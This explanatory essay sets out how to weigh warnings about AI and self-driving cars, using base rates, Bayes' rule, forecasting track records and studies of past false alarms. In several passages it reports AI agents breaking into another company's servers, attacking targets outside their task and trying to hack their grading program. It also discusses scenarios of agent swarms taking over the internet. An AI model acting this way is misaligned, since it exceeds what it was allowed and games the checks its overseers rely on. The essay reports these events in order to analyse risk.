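# Are warnings about dangerous AI and self-driving cars alarmist? How to judge warnings about new technology

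## The dispute and the terms needed to judge it

Warnings that thinking machines might escape human control are about as old as artificial intelligence (AI). The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control from people. Norbert Wiener, also a mathematician, warned in 1960 that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that people would be unable to stop them. ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) recounts this history. Warnings about self-driving cars are newer and more modest, and mostly concern a car hurting someone because its software misread the road. Critics call both kinds of warning alarmist or premature. Defenders of both often reply that the companies building these systems acknowledge the dangers themselves.

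### What each side says

A much-repeated form of the objection comes from Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who taught AI at Stanford, built AI systems at Google and in 2015 was working for the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Colonists there might one day be dying of pollution, he said, but that was hundreds of years off, and "it's just not productive to work on that right now". Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, quotes him telling a San Francisco conference a year later, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." He did not mind other people forming committees to study the question, but he did not want to sit on one.

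Ng gave a reason for thinking that the software of 2015 could not become dangerous. Translation programs had by then processed more English and Chinese text than any person could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different ideas. He gave no comparable reason for his dates, and the need for new ideas doesn't show how soon someone will have them. He said it might be hundreds of years or thousands, and that he didn't know.

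Ng took a harder line before the US Senate. The *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* has the phrase "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe" in its title, and Ng wrote in it that he saw no plausible path from AI to human extinction. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, dates the statement to December 2023. Ng still held this view in September 2026, when he told Bloomberg TV that such warnings were "much more science fiction than science".

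Ng still supports some safety rules. In the Senate statement he compared AI to the electric motor, which can drive a blender, a car or a weapon, and argued that governments should regulate the blender and the car but not the motor. He listed self-driving cars among the things that need good rules. At the 2016 conference he had himself warned about a problem with self-driving cars at construction sites and suggested a possible remedy. A construction worker can stop a human driver by holding up a hand, but a self-driving car may need another signal, perhaps from a Wi-Fi beacon that the worker carries.

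On 14 September 2026, President Donald Trump posted that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was "a HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He was responding to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and other technology leaders. Amodei had called for slower AI development two days earlier, and the others had agreed with him.

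The other side's whole case is that an outsider can hardly be an alarmist for repeating what those leaders say themselves. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as signatories of a one-sentence statement in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the industry's products in *Import AI 431* (2025) as "extremely powerful systems that we do not fully understand".

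### Four charges in one word

"Alarmist" covers at least four complaints. A critic may mean that the danger is unreal, that it is exaggerated, that it is too far off to act on, or that talking about it does harm. Ng has made all four at one time or another. Trump moved between two of them in a couple of days. On 13 September The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, and by the next day he was calling the whole thing a hoax. The complaints call for different evidence, and some of them conflict, since a danger that will be serious in a few centuries is not imaginary.

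To show that a danger is unreal, a critic has to show that every route to the harm fails at some step. Ng objects to this demand. He wrote that he can no more prove that AI won't kill everyone than prove that radio waves leaving Earth won't lead aliens here to wipe us out. His objection is fair when a warning amounts to "it could happen", but if the warning sets out its steps, the critic can be expected to name the one that fails. Trump instead called the fears "even wilder" than the investigation into his links with Russia and the "Global Warming Scam", as quoted in RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). That comparison gives no information about what AI systems can do, and warnings about the climate have strong scientific evidence behind them. Calling the fears a "hoax" also adds a charge of dishonesty, which would need evidence about what the people giving the warnings really believe.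 Ng grants that some of them are sincere.

The charge of exaggeration needs a size, or at least a comparison between the danger claimed and the danger that the evidence supports. Here Ng did supply something to argue with. He broke an AI takeover into steps and put a probability on each:

- a leading AI system goes rogue and adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 1 in 1,000 over the next century;
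- other leading AI systems fail to notice and stop it: less than 1 in 100;
- the rogue system gains the means to kill everyone, for example through nuclear weapons: less than 1 in 100.

Multiplying these figures gives 1 in 10 million. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable, and the result depends heavily on the inputs. Someone who put each step at 1 in 10 would get 1 in 1,000, which is ten thousand times Ng's figure. The steps are also less independent than a quick multiplication suggests, because a system able to evade every other AI is probably better than most at getting weapons. Ng's low first figure relied on the observation, made in 2023, that advanced systems already knew to obey the law. That observation became harder to defend in July 2026, when, as ABC7 reports, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into another AI company's servers. Still,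 the calculation is the right kind of evidence for the charge of alarmism, because anyone who disagrees can identify the step they dispute.

Judging the charge that a danger is "too far off" requires evidence about when the danger will arrive and how long precautions take to prepare. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) makes this charge about existential risk from AI, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. It grants that people must eventually face such a risk, but calls it "not the pressing problem alarmists think it is". It cites a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence, and adds that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of a human technician. Such evidence goes out of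 date. Fourteen months later, AI systems were helping to build their own successors, which Amodei gave as one of his reasons for slowing down.

The last charge is that warnings do harm. Ng told the Senate that talk of extinction puts students off a career in AI and takes Congress's attention away from products that are risky now. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, called predictions of catastrophe by 2030 "irresponsible", according to Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, though he said in the same interview that concerns about AI safety are legitimate. Supporting the charge would require figures on how many students turned away and evidence of which bills Congress neglected, and Ng's statement has no such figures. Even good figures would not show whether the danger is real, since a warning about a real hazard can also cause a panic.

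Several of these critics also question motives. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks attributes the alarm to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". Ng thinks large companies stoke fear to get rules that keep out smaller rivals. A motive affects how much to trust someone's word, but it doesn't change how large the danger is. The builders' testimony is similarly limited. It bears on whether there is a danger and how big it might be, but hardly at all on whether talking about it does harm.

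The word "alarmist" is more useful with one meaning. A warning is alarmist if it claims more danger than the evidence available at the time supports, whether the danger is exaggerated or unreal. A warning or a precaution is premature if it would do more good later, which is the complaint behind the Mars comparison. Any harm caused by voicing a warning should be weighed against its benefits, whether or not the warning is sound.

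### Reasonable warnings and true warnings

The phrase "available at the time" matters because the fair test of a warning is what its author knew, or could have found out, when giving it, not whether it came true. Suppose an engineer finds cracked brake parts in three of ten prototype cars and warns against selling the model, unaware that the factory has already changed the supplier. The cars are fine, but the engineer was still right to speak. If a neighbour predicts a crash because they dislike the look of the car, they deserve no credit for the prediction even if the car crashes a month later.

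Sceptics' forecasts deserve the same test. In 2015 Ng had good evidence for his view that the programs of the day were nowhere near human intelligence, but very little for his forecast of "hundreds of years", whether or not it proves right. The Brookings piece cited a survey of researchers in July 2025, so its position may have been reasonable then, but a reader deciding what to believe in late 2026 has to use the evidence available by that time. People who quote old predictions at each other tend to confuse whether somebody judged well in the past with whether the danger is real now.

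A decision about a warning can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm, or false positive, is a warning about a danger that proves not to exist. A missed hazard, or false negative, is a real danger that nobody acted on in time. With the same evidence, people who want to miss fewer hazards must accept more false alarms. Senator Bernie Sanders openly accepted that trade-off in late 2026, when he called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, quotes him as expecting to be called "an alarmist" and conceding that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but saying he would rather be "safe than sorry". If the alarm is false, Ng's discouraged students are among those harmed by this preference for caution.

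### Base rates and likelihood ratios

One way to start estimating how likely a warning is to be true is to look at the base rate, the share of comparable past warnings that proved true. Ng appeals to something like it when he points senators to the Pessimists Archive, a website that documents past worries about new technologies, many of which proved unjustified. But calculating a base rate requires counting both false alarms and true warnings by the same rule.

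The other ingredient is the evidence for the particular warning. Its strength is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence would turn up just as often either way, so it should change nobody's mind. Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of evidence, joins the two ingredients. In its odds form it reads:

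odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that the danger is real divided by the probability that it is not, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9.

In an invented example, someone warns that new software for a robotaxi, a taxi with no human driver, brakes too late for pedestrians at night. One in ten comparable warnings has proved true. Engineers stage a trial, and the car brakes late. Faulty software would brake late in 60% of trials, and sound software in 10%, perhaps because of a dirty sensor. The likelihood ratio is 60% divided by 10%, or 6, so the odds that the warning is true rise from 1:9 to 6:9, a probability of 40%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 such warnings, 10 are true and 90 false. The car would brake late in 6 of the 10 and 9 of the 90, so the warning is true in 6 of the 15 cases of late braking,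 or 40%. If the car had braked in time, the likelihood ratio would have been 40% divided by 90%, and the probability would have fallen to just under 5%.

So this warning is still more likely false than true after a fairly damning trial, because the base rate was low. A second late stop would raise the probability that the warning is true to 80%, if the two stops had independent causes.

The rule also shows how much evidence it would take to change some of the sceptics' estimates. Huang said that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending by 2030. If he meant that literally, no evidence could change his estimate, since zero times anything is zero. Raising Ng's estimate from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 would take a likelihood ratio of about 100,000. Five independent findings would be enough if each were ten times as probable if the danger is real as if it is not. Five news reports of the same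 incident would not be enough, because they are not independent.

Judging a warning then comes down to these steps, in order:

1. State the claim so that someone could check it.
2. Consult the record of past warnings for a base rate, and for the reasons why people ignored true warnings and believed false ones.
3. Weigh the source, including companies that warn about their own products.
4. Examine the evidence, for dangerous AI and for self-driving cars separately.
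5. Decide whether to act now or wait.
6. Compare uncertain future harms with harms that are already happening.

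## Restating a warning as claims that can be checked

Nobody can check the statement "AI is dangerous", because it leaves open what will go wrong, how badly and by when. The same is true of "self-driving cars are perfectly safe". Before looking for evidence, it helps to rewrite such a statement in six parts:

1. the harm: what goes wrong, for whom and on what scale;
2. the route: the steps that lead to it;
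3. the conditions: what has to happen, or stay as it is, for the route to remain open;
4. the probability;
5. the date by which the harm would occur;
6. the action that the speaker wants, and from whom.

Someone might warn that robotaxis are a menace to cyclists. A version that can be checked is that robotaxis in one city will injure more cyclists per million miles than human drivers do, because their sensors lose track of a bicycle that passes behind a parked van. The prediction applies if the company expands into the narrow streets of the old town without fitting better sensors. The speaker thinks it will more likely than not come true by the end of next year, and wants the city to keep the cars out of the old town until they pass a test. The city can count injuries, and an engineer can test this week whether the sensors lose track of a bicycle behind a parked van.

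Few real warnings include all six parts. When one is missing, it is better to write "missing" than to guess. A critic who fills the gap with something absurd refutes a claim nobody made, and a supporter can fill it later with whatever came true.

### Three statements taken apart

The table applies this to three statements. The first is Ng's 2015 remark about evil AI, which a forum thread, *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, quotes at length ("UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI). The second is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The third is Amodei's September warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). It concerns AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, and swarms of them working together. A misaligned agent pursues aims its makers did not intend.

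| | Ng, 2015 | Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Amodei, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | AI "turns evil" | Floods of propaganda, loss of all jobs, loss of control of civilisation | Lasting takeover of the internet, perhaps costing hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Route | Missing | Mostly missing; companies race to build systems they cannot control | A swarm of agents hijacks computers |
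| Conditions | AI first becomes far better than in 2015 | No pause and no shared safety rules | Agents become more capable but stay about as misaligned |
| Probability | "Maybe" | Missing | Missing |
| Date | Hundreds or thousands of years away, or unknown | Missing | 6 to 12 months: March to September 2027 |
| Action | None for now | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Slow down, with outside evaluators inside companies, then national and global coordination |

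Ng admitted that his date was a guess. He was firm only that the danger was "just so far away" and that he saw no productive way to work on it. Only a disaster could prove the date too late, so it makes little sense to wait for that test. The claim about productive work is easier to check. Amodei calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI can go wrong. He thinks the models of 2023 were still too weak for this, and compares studying their risks to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. If he is right, Ng had good reason to see little to work on in 2015, but the wait lasted about ten years, not hundreds.

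In the same remarks, Ng himself warned that smarter machines might displace workers much faster than industrialisation displaced farm labourers, and he called this the bigger worry. He gave no date or number for this warning either.

The pause letter, which has collected more than 31,000 signatures, is vague about the danger but fairly exact about the remedy. It states that advanced AI "can pose profound risks", that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" and that even their creators could not reliably control these systems. But it puts the frightening outcomes as questions, such as "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?", rather than as predictions. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) filled some gaps. It explained that a model's power could be measured by the computation used to train it. The institute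 hoped that companies would use the six months to agree on how to proceed more safely, and expected the wider reforms to take longer. It also acknowledged that it might be wrong in thinking that human-level AI was possible and closer than many expected.

The companies did not pause, and a year later Aguirre (2024) wrote for the institute in *The Pause Letter* that if anything they had sped up. Governments did more. The US president ordered developers to share safety test results, 28 countries signed a declaration at a British summit, and the European Parliament passed the EU's AI Act. More than three years after the letter, humans have not lost control of civilisation to machines. That counts against anyone who took the letter to mean that catastrophe was months away, but the letter set no deadline.

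Two of the companies eventually paused some training voluntarily, after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks, Forlini (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. Anthropic's lasted several weeks, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Some people in the industry credited a newer letter, "Pacing the Frontier", with prompting the pauses. In it, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build a way to slow development if needed.

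The 2023 letter may still have been premature. Amodei, who now wants to slow down, writes that a pause "made little sense back then" because researchers could not have used the time well. This is a strong objection to a pause for technical research, but a weaker one to a pause for getting rival companies to coordinate, which the institute said was its main aim. The companies did not need more powerful models to coordinate, and in 2026 their employees were still asking for a way to do it.

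### Amodei's warning as a testable claim

Amodei's warning has every part except a probability. He based it on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. He wrote that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with greater abilities and similar misalignment "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control.

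News reports altered this slightly. In the summary line of *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026), swarms "could take over the internet as soon as six months from now". The essay described an ability, but this line describes an event, and it drops the later half of the time range. ABC7 kept the range but added that this might happen "unless companies devoted more time to putting safeguards in place". The essay links missing guardrails to the growing damage after a takeover, while the takeover itself depends on the swarm being more capable and no better aligned. Each change would affect how to score the prediction in 2027, so it is worth finding the original wording first.

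The missing probability matters more. "It's my worry" could describe a 1% chance of a takeover or a 30% chance. If a takeover would cost $300 billion, the expected loss would be $3 billion at 1% and $90 billion at 30%.

As of early December 2026, the prediction has neither come true nor failed, because the period it covers doesn't start until March. But the conditions are changing. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that by November Anthropic had begun working with evaluators who have employee-like access, and that a White House accord had advocated similar steps across the industry. It also proposes legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

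### Scoring "could" and "unless"

A statement that something could happen is true whether or not it happens. Giving a probability makes a warning easier to check, though checking takes longer than critics tend to assume. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% a year, another puts it at 0.1%, and a listener finds them equally credible. A year without a catastrophe has a probability of 90% on the first view and 99.9% on the second, a likelihood ratio of about 0.9. The listener's confidence in the more worried forecaster therefore falls from 50% to 47% after one such year, and to 26% after ten. The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence against the higher forecast after one year and fairly good evidence after ten, provided that the forecaster gave a figure at the start and kept to it.

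Warnings that contain "unless" are hard to check for a different reason. Suppose someone predicts harm unless companies improve their safeguards, the companies improve them, and no harm follows. The safeguards may have worked, or the danger may never have existed. A self-defeating warning is one that prompts action which prevents the harm, so that it later looks mistaken. But a speaker can also use this possibility to excuse a warning that was wrong, because some safeguard has nearly always improved a little. The remedy is to specify in advance which improvements would be enough to prevent the harm. If Amodei thinks that evaluators at one company would not be enough, he cannot credit them if 2027 passes without the harm.

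Most routes to harm have steps that people can observe before the final outcome. Agents have already attacked targets that nobody gave them, and ABC7 reports incidents at Anthropic and Meta as well as OpenAI. Capability is also rising fast. The historian Rutger Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, cites an investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, which found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The next things to check are whether stronger models remain as misaligned, and whether agents can keep control of computers whose owners are trying to recover them. There is some evidence against that last step. Nolan reports that Redwood Research, an outside group that examined OpenAI's agents, found that they were trying to get a high score, not pursuing a longer-term scheme. Such agents have less reason to keep a botnet running after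 the test is over.

It also helps to ask what evidence the speaker would accept as disproof. "Could be capable of" is a claim about ability, which engineers can test without waiting for anyone to use it. They could build a sealed copy of ordinary networks and let the strongest agents of September 2027 try to seize the machines and hold them against human defenders. If the agents failed badly, Amodei would have been wrong about the date, though he could still be right about a later one. He would have been right if they succeeded, even if no agent had attacked the real internet. Ng should likewise say what a laboratory would have to observe before he stopped calling the danger far away.

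An earlier prediction by Amodei is hard to judge because its terms weren't settled first. In early 2025 he said that in six to nine months AI would do "up to 90%" of the work of writing code. Fortune (2026) judged this largely true at Anthropic. Whether he was right depends on whose code he meant, and any lower figure would also fit "up to 90%".

### Have AI safety advocates cried wolf?

Critics complain that advocates predicted disaster from one AI model after another, and that none followed when the models were released. In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the boy shouts that a wolf is there now, and the villagers find out at once that it isn't. A critic making the same charge should be able to cite specific, dated predictions that failed.

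The best-known warnings about AI, the 2023 pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction that followed it, give no date for a catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said in 2023 that he expected AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call his forecast a failure before 2043. Critics also bring up GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first held back in 2019 because it was concerned about misuse such as disinformation, not the end of the world.

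Part of the complaint holds up under this test, because some advocates wanted strict controls on models that turned out to be fairly harmless. A demand for precautions implies a danger large enough to justify them, and that can be alarmist even if the demand doesn't predict disaster without them. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, accuses some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 of demanding "extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them". He names nobody, so his accusation is hard to check too. He does mention sensational social media accounts, which a search confined to open letters would miss. So even if the famous documents are not alarmist, other warnings about AI may be.

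Anyone who counts failed warnings should also count failed reassurances. Bregman reports that the engineer Dan Luu checked 26 predictions by Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, and found all but one wrong. In 2024 Zitron called generative AI "a dead-end technology that has peaked". In 2025 he thought Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that Google's chief executive should lose his job over it. A year later Gemini had 750 million. Bregman contrasts Zitron with Daniel Kokotajlo, who correctly predicted in 2021 that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and do tasks on their own, and that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots.

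Bregman wants his readers to panic, and he chose one of the least accurate sceptics and one of the most accurate worriers. A fair count would need a list that someone drew up before knowing the results. His examples concern what AI can do and how many people use it, not whether it causes a catastrophe. They weaken the claim that AI is harmless because it has stopped improving, but they give much less support to the prediction in *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others, that AI kills most of humanity in 2030. Bregman says that events are running five months ahead of that scenario, but this refers to its early steps, in which AI speeds up AI research. The later steps need further assumptions about what goals the systems would have and whether anyone could stop them.

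A long run of correct reassurances can also mislead. Someone who predicts every January that AI will not cause a catastrophe that year may build up a perfect record while the danger grows.

### Errors of timing and errors of substance

A forecast can be wrong about what will happen or only about when. One of the better tests of old forecasts covers *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations as very likely by the end of the century. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes how a panel of eight experts later rated each forecast "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" or "What?". A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" or better, and about 45 of the 100 passed. Forecasts about business computers and satellite broadcasts to homes were rated high,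 while those about human hibernation and digging with nuclear explosives were rated low.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser considers whether they meant something weaker, but a second list in the book suggests they didn't. They rated the 25 "less likely" developments on that list as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five", which means odds of up to 5 to 1, or a probability of up to 83%. The main list was supposed to be even more likely, so at least 83 of its 100 forecasts should have come true.

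We can't tell whether 45% was better or worse than ordinary informed opinion, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same list. Some forecasts were so ambiguous that the panellists disagreed widely about them. The score also doesn't distinguish late forecasts from wrong ones, since "Not Yet" and "Oops" both count as failures.

In an earlier forum post, *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser gave his impression that futurists were fairly good at judging what would become technically possible, often too optimistic about when, and poor at foreseeing the social consequences. He thought educated people in general had greatly underestimated what would become possible. He had not done a systematic survey, and one commenter pointed out the risk of studying only the forecasters who were famously right or spectacularly wrong. Another commenter gave the example of airships, which writers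 correctly expected to fly but also expected to capture cities and sink navies.

Stricter grading gives well-known futurists much lower scores. Admirers of the inventor Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86% accuracy, but a strict reading of the list they rely on gives him about 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku gets about 3% for roughly the first half of a 1997 book, and the business author Patrick Dixon gets about 10%. These low scores come from a single grader, who left out Kaku's statements that something "may" happen because no outcome could contradict them. Scores also depend on how bold the forecasts were. The economist Bryan Caplan reported winning all 23 of his settled public bets, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions.

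Almost all these forecasts were about inventions, and many were hopeful, so the scores do not give a base rate for warnings. But if warnings go wrong in similar ways, their dates and any detailed account of what a technology will do to society deserve more doubt than the claim that the technology will become powerful. Missing a date once may be an error of timing, but Kurzweil's forecasts of life expectancy look worse than that. In 2001 he expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, which was thirteen years away.

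## How often past warnings proved right

Estimating how often warnings prove right requires a list of past warnings and a later verdict on each. Two studies have tried to do this for health and environmental hazards. Allan Mazur, who taught at Syracuse University, judged 13 of 31 warnings false. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed overreactions and agreed that only four were needless. The results differ mostly because the studies counted different things.

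### Mazur's 31 warnings

Mazur's *True Warnings and False Alarms* takes its cases from a 1977 book by Edward Lawless about technologies that caused public controversy between 1948 and 1971. Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004) lists asbestos, the insecticide DDT, the drug thalidomide, the flavouring MSG, X-rays and the storage of radioactive waste among them. Mazur chose old cases because scientists had learned a lot about them since 1977. His method assumes that scientists eventually agree on whether an alleged hazard exists. He looked for features, visible from the start, that separated the true warnings from the false ones.

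He found 18 of the warnings true and 13 false, according to "True Warnings and False Alarms," a review in *Resources*, the magazine of the book's publisher. That is a base rate of 58% for true warnings.

The clearest early sign that a warning was true was a reputable scientific source. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at a recognised institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared on their own than if the news was already full of other health scares. Those that journalists or campaigners hyped were true about as often as those that got routine coverage, so heavy publicity was not a good reason to dismiss a warning in these cases.

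The signs of a true warning can fail, as they did with Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, which warned about DDT. Carson had some scientific training but wrote as a journalist and a citizen, and her book came out soon after scares over thalidomide and over weedkiller on cranberries. Her warning therefore lacked both signs, yet DDT did harm wildlife.

The 58% applies only to warnings that became public controversies. Lawless would have had no reason to include a hazard that everyone accepted at once or a warning that nobody noticed. With only 31 cases, the margin of error would be about 17 percentage points either way, even if they were a random draw from all such controversies. Mazur also found his signs in the same cases he used to demonstrate them. With several possible signs and so few cases, one or two might look useful by chance, so a proper test would apply them to warnings from a later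 period.

### Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases

*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, appeared in a 2013 European Environment Agency report that was mostly about missed hazards. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require protective action before a danger is proved. Critics say it leads governments to regulate risks that are tiny or don't exist. The editors of the agency's first volume on the subject, published in 2001, asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received none they considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner therefore searched the literature, interviewed people in industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that someone had called an overreaction.

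They accepted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if it met two conditions:

- the authorities suspected a risk and took measures to reduce it;
- later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which they put at 67% or more, that the activity did not pose the risk originally suspected.

A decision to study the risk further did not count as a measure. For each case they looked first at reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then at national reviews, and at individual studies if there was nothing better. Counting the entries in their list gives these totals:

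| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Undecided ("the jury is still out") | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

So about a third were real risks and slightly more than a third were undecided. The four false positives were saccharin, the restrictions on irradiated food, the 1976 American vaccination campaign against swine flu, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a blight returned. Hansen and Tickner thought the original decisions were mostly defensible. Saccharin gave rats bladder cancer, for example, and regulators could not have known that the mechanism would turn out not to matter in humans, so the warning was mistaken but not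 alarmist.

### Why "four of 88" is not a false-alarm rate

The list included a case only if someone had called it an overreaction, and Hansen and Tickner upheld that accusation in four of the 88 cases. This does not show that fewer than 5% of warnings are false, because the cases are not a sample of all warnings, or even of all regulations. Calculating a false-alarm rate for regulation would require a list of all precautionary rules, including those that nobody complained about.

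The definition also leaves out false alarms that governments didn't act on. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism is about as clear a false alarm as any on the list, and it led some British parents to refuse the vaccine. The definition excludes it because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Leaving out such cases makes sense in a study of regulation, but an estimate of how often warnings are wrong should include them.

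The 32 undecided cases matter even more. It is hard to prove that something is harmless. At the time of the chapter, the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed only one substance as "probably not carcinogenic to humans". If an alarm counts as false only when scientists are confident there is no danger, many false alarms will stay undecided for decades.

The result therefore depends heavily on how one treats these groups. The shares below exclude the 13 cases in the two mixed categories, where there was some risk but the argument was about its extent or about side effects. Of the 32 cases with a firm verdict, 4 (12.5%) were false. Counting the 11 unregulated alarms as false raises the share to 15 of 43, or 35%, and counting the undecided cases as false too raises it to 47 of 75, or 63%. The last figure is surely too high, since some of the undecided risks will prove real, and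 one of the unregulated alarms concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that did injure women. All these shares also rely on the list's own verdicts, which could be disputed.

### What critics of precaution say

Some people dispute the verdicts. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) first published the count in a journal, in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, and concluded that worries about false positives were not a reasonable argument against the precautionary principle. Cox (2007) replied in *Regulatory False Positives* that they had labelled many highly uncertain risks "real". According to Cox, they had, for instance, treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values and statistical associations as known causes. They had also assumed that children swallowed contaminated soil, and used this as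 evidence that fears about dioxin were justified. Such criteria could make even a nonexistent risk count as real, which could also explain why they found so few false alarms.

Writers also disagree about cases that Hansen and Tickner list as undecided. One is industrial chemicals suspected of disrupting human hormones. An article from the Hoover Institution, a think tank in California, argues that some of the key findings that first suggested this effect have been retracted or cannot be reproduced, and that regulators invoke precaution anyway. Another undecided case is electromagnetic fields. Mazur uses power lines to show that scientists can settle a question, because research doesn't support the claim that their fields noticeably increase leukaemia.

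The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky and other critics also argue that precaution has drawbacks its supporters overlook, because it can hold back new technology and its benefits, including benefits to health. One critic, John Graham, says precaution stopped the United States from building nuclear plants after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 and left the country dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner reply that high costs had already led utilities to cancel or postpone many plants. The critics' general point is harder to answer. According to the National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, erring on the side of caution is protective only if there are no large opportunity costs and people can remove the suspected hazard without creating significant new ones. Yet Hansen and Tickner do not count a rule as a false positive if it reduces a real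 risk but creates a larger one, though many people would call such a rule an overreaction.

Hansen and Tickner argue that false positives are rare, usually short-lived and sometimes useful, because they lead to research and innovation. Their own cases only partly support this. Food irradiation was not a short-lived mistake, since American regulators approved no new uses of it from the late 1960s until the early 1980s. The research that follows a mistaken rule also may not make up for the losses the rule caused. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that calculating the net cost would require a full assessment, which they didn't have for any of the four cases.

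The critics' own record is mixed. Wildavsky and others held that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests, lakes or crops. A government research programme reported in 1996 that most forests did seem unaffected, but that acid rain had damaged some sensitive ones, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern states. Critics had also dismissed the destruction of the ozone layer, global warming, and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. Even if Cox's objections ruled out half of the 28 "real" risks, about one in six accusations of false alarm would still have been aimed at a genuine hazard. So the claim that a warning is a false alarm also needs evidence, even when it comes from someone who has studied past scares.

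The two studies also overlap and sometimes disagree. Hansen and Tickner cite Mazur as calling the alarms over MSG and mercury in fish false, but judge both risks real. If they are right, and both alarms were among Mazur's 13 false ones, the share of warnings in his study that proved right rises from 58% to 65%. Mazur considers the cranberry scare false, while Hansen and Tickner consider it undecided. A few changed verdicts make little difference to Mazur's total, but Hansen and Tickner's count of false alarms would double from four to eight if four of their 32 undecided cases turned out to be false.

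### Updating a base rate on the source

Suppose university engineers publish a study warning that the laser sensors on robotaxis can damage the eyes of people standing nearby. Mazur studied this kind of health warning, so the odds that it is true start at 18 to 13.

The next step is to adjust the odds for the source, which requires knowing what share of the true warnings and what share of the false ones came from scientists. "More than twice as often" isn't enough to work out these shares, but it limits the possibilities. In one split that fits, scientists gave 15 of the 31 warnings and 12 were true, while officials and advocates gave the other 16 and 6 were true. That makes 80% of the scientists' warnings true and 37.5% of the others.

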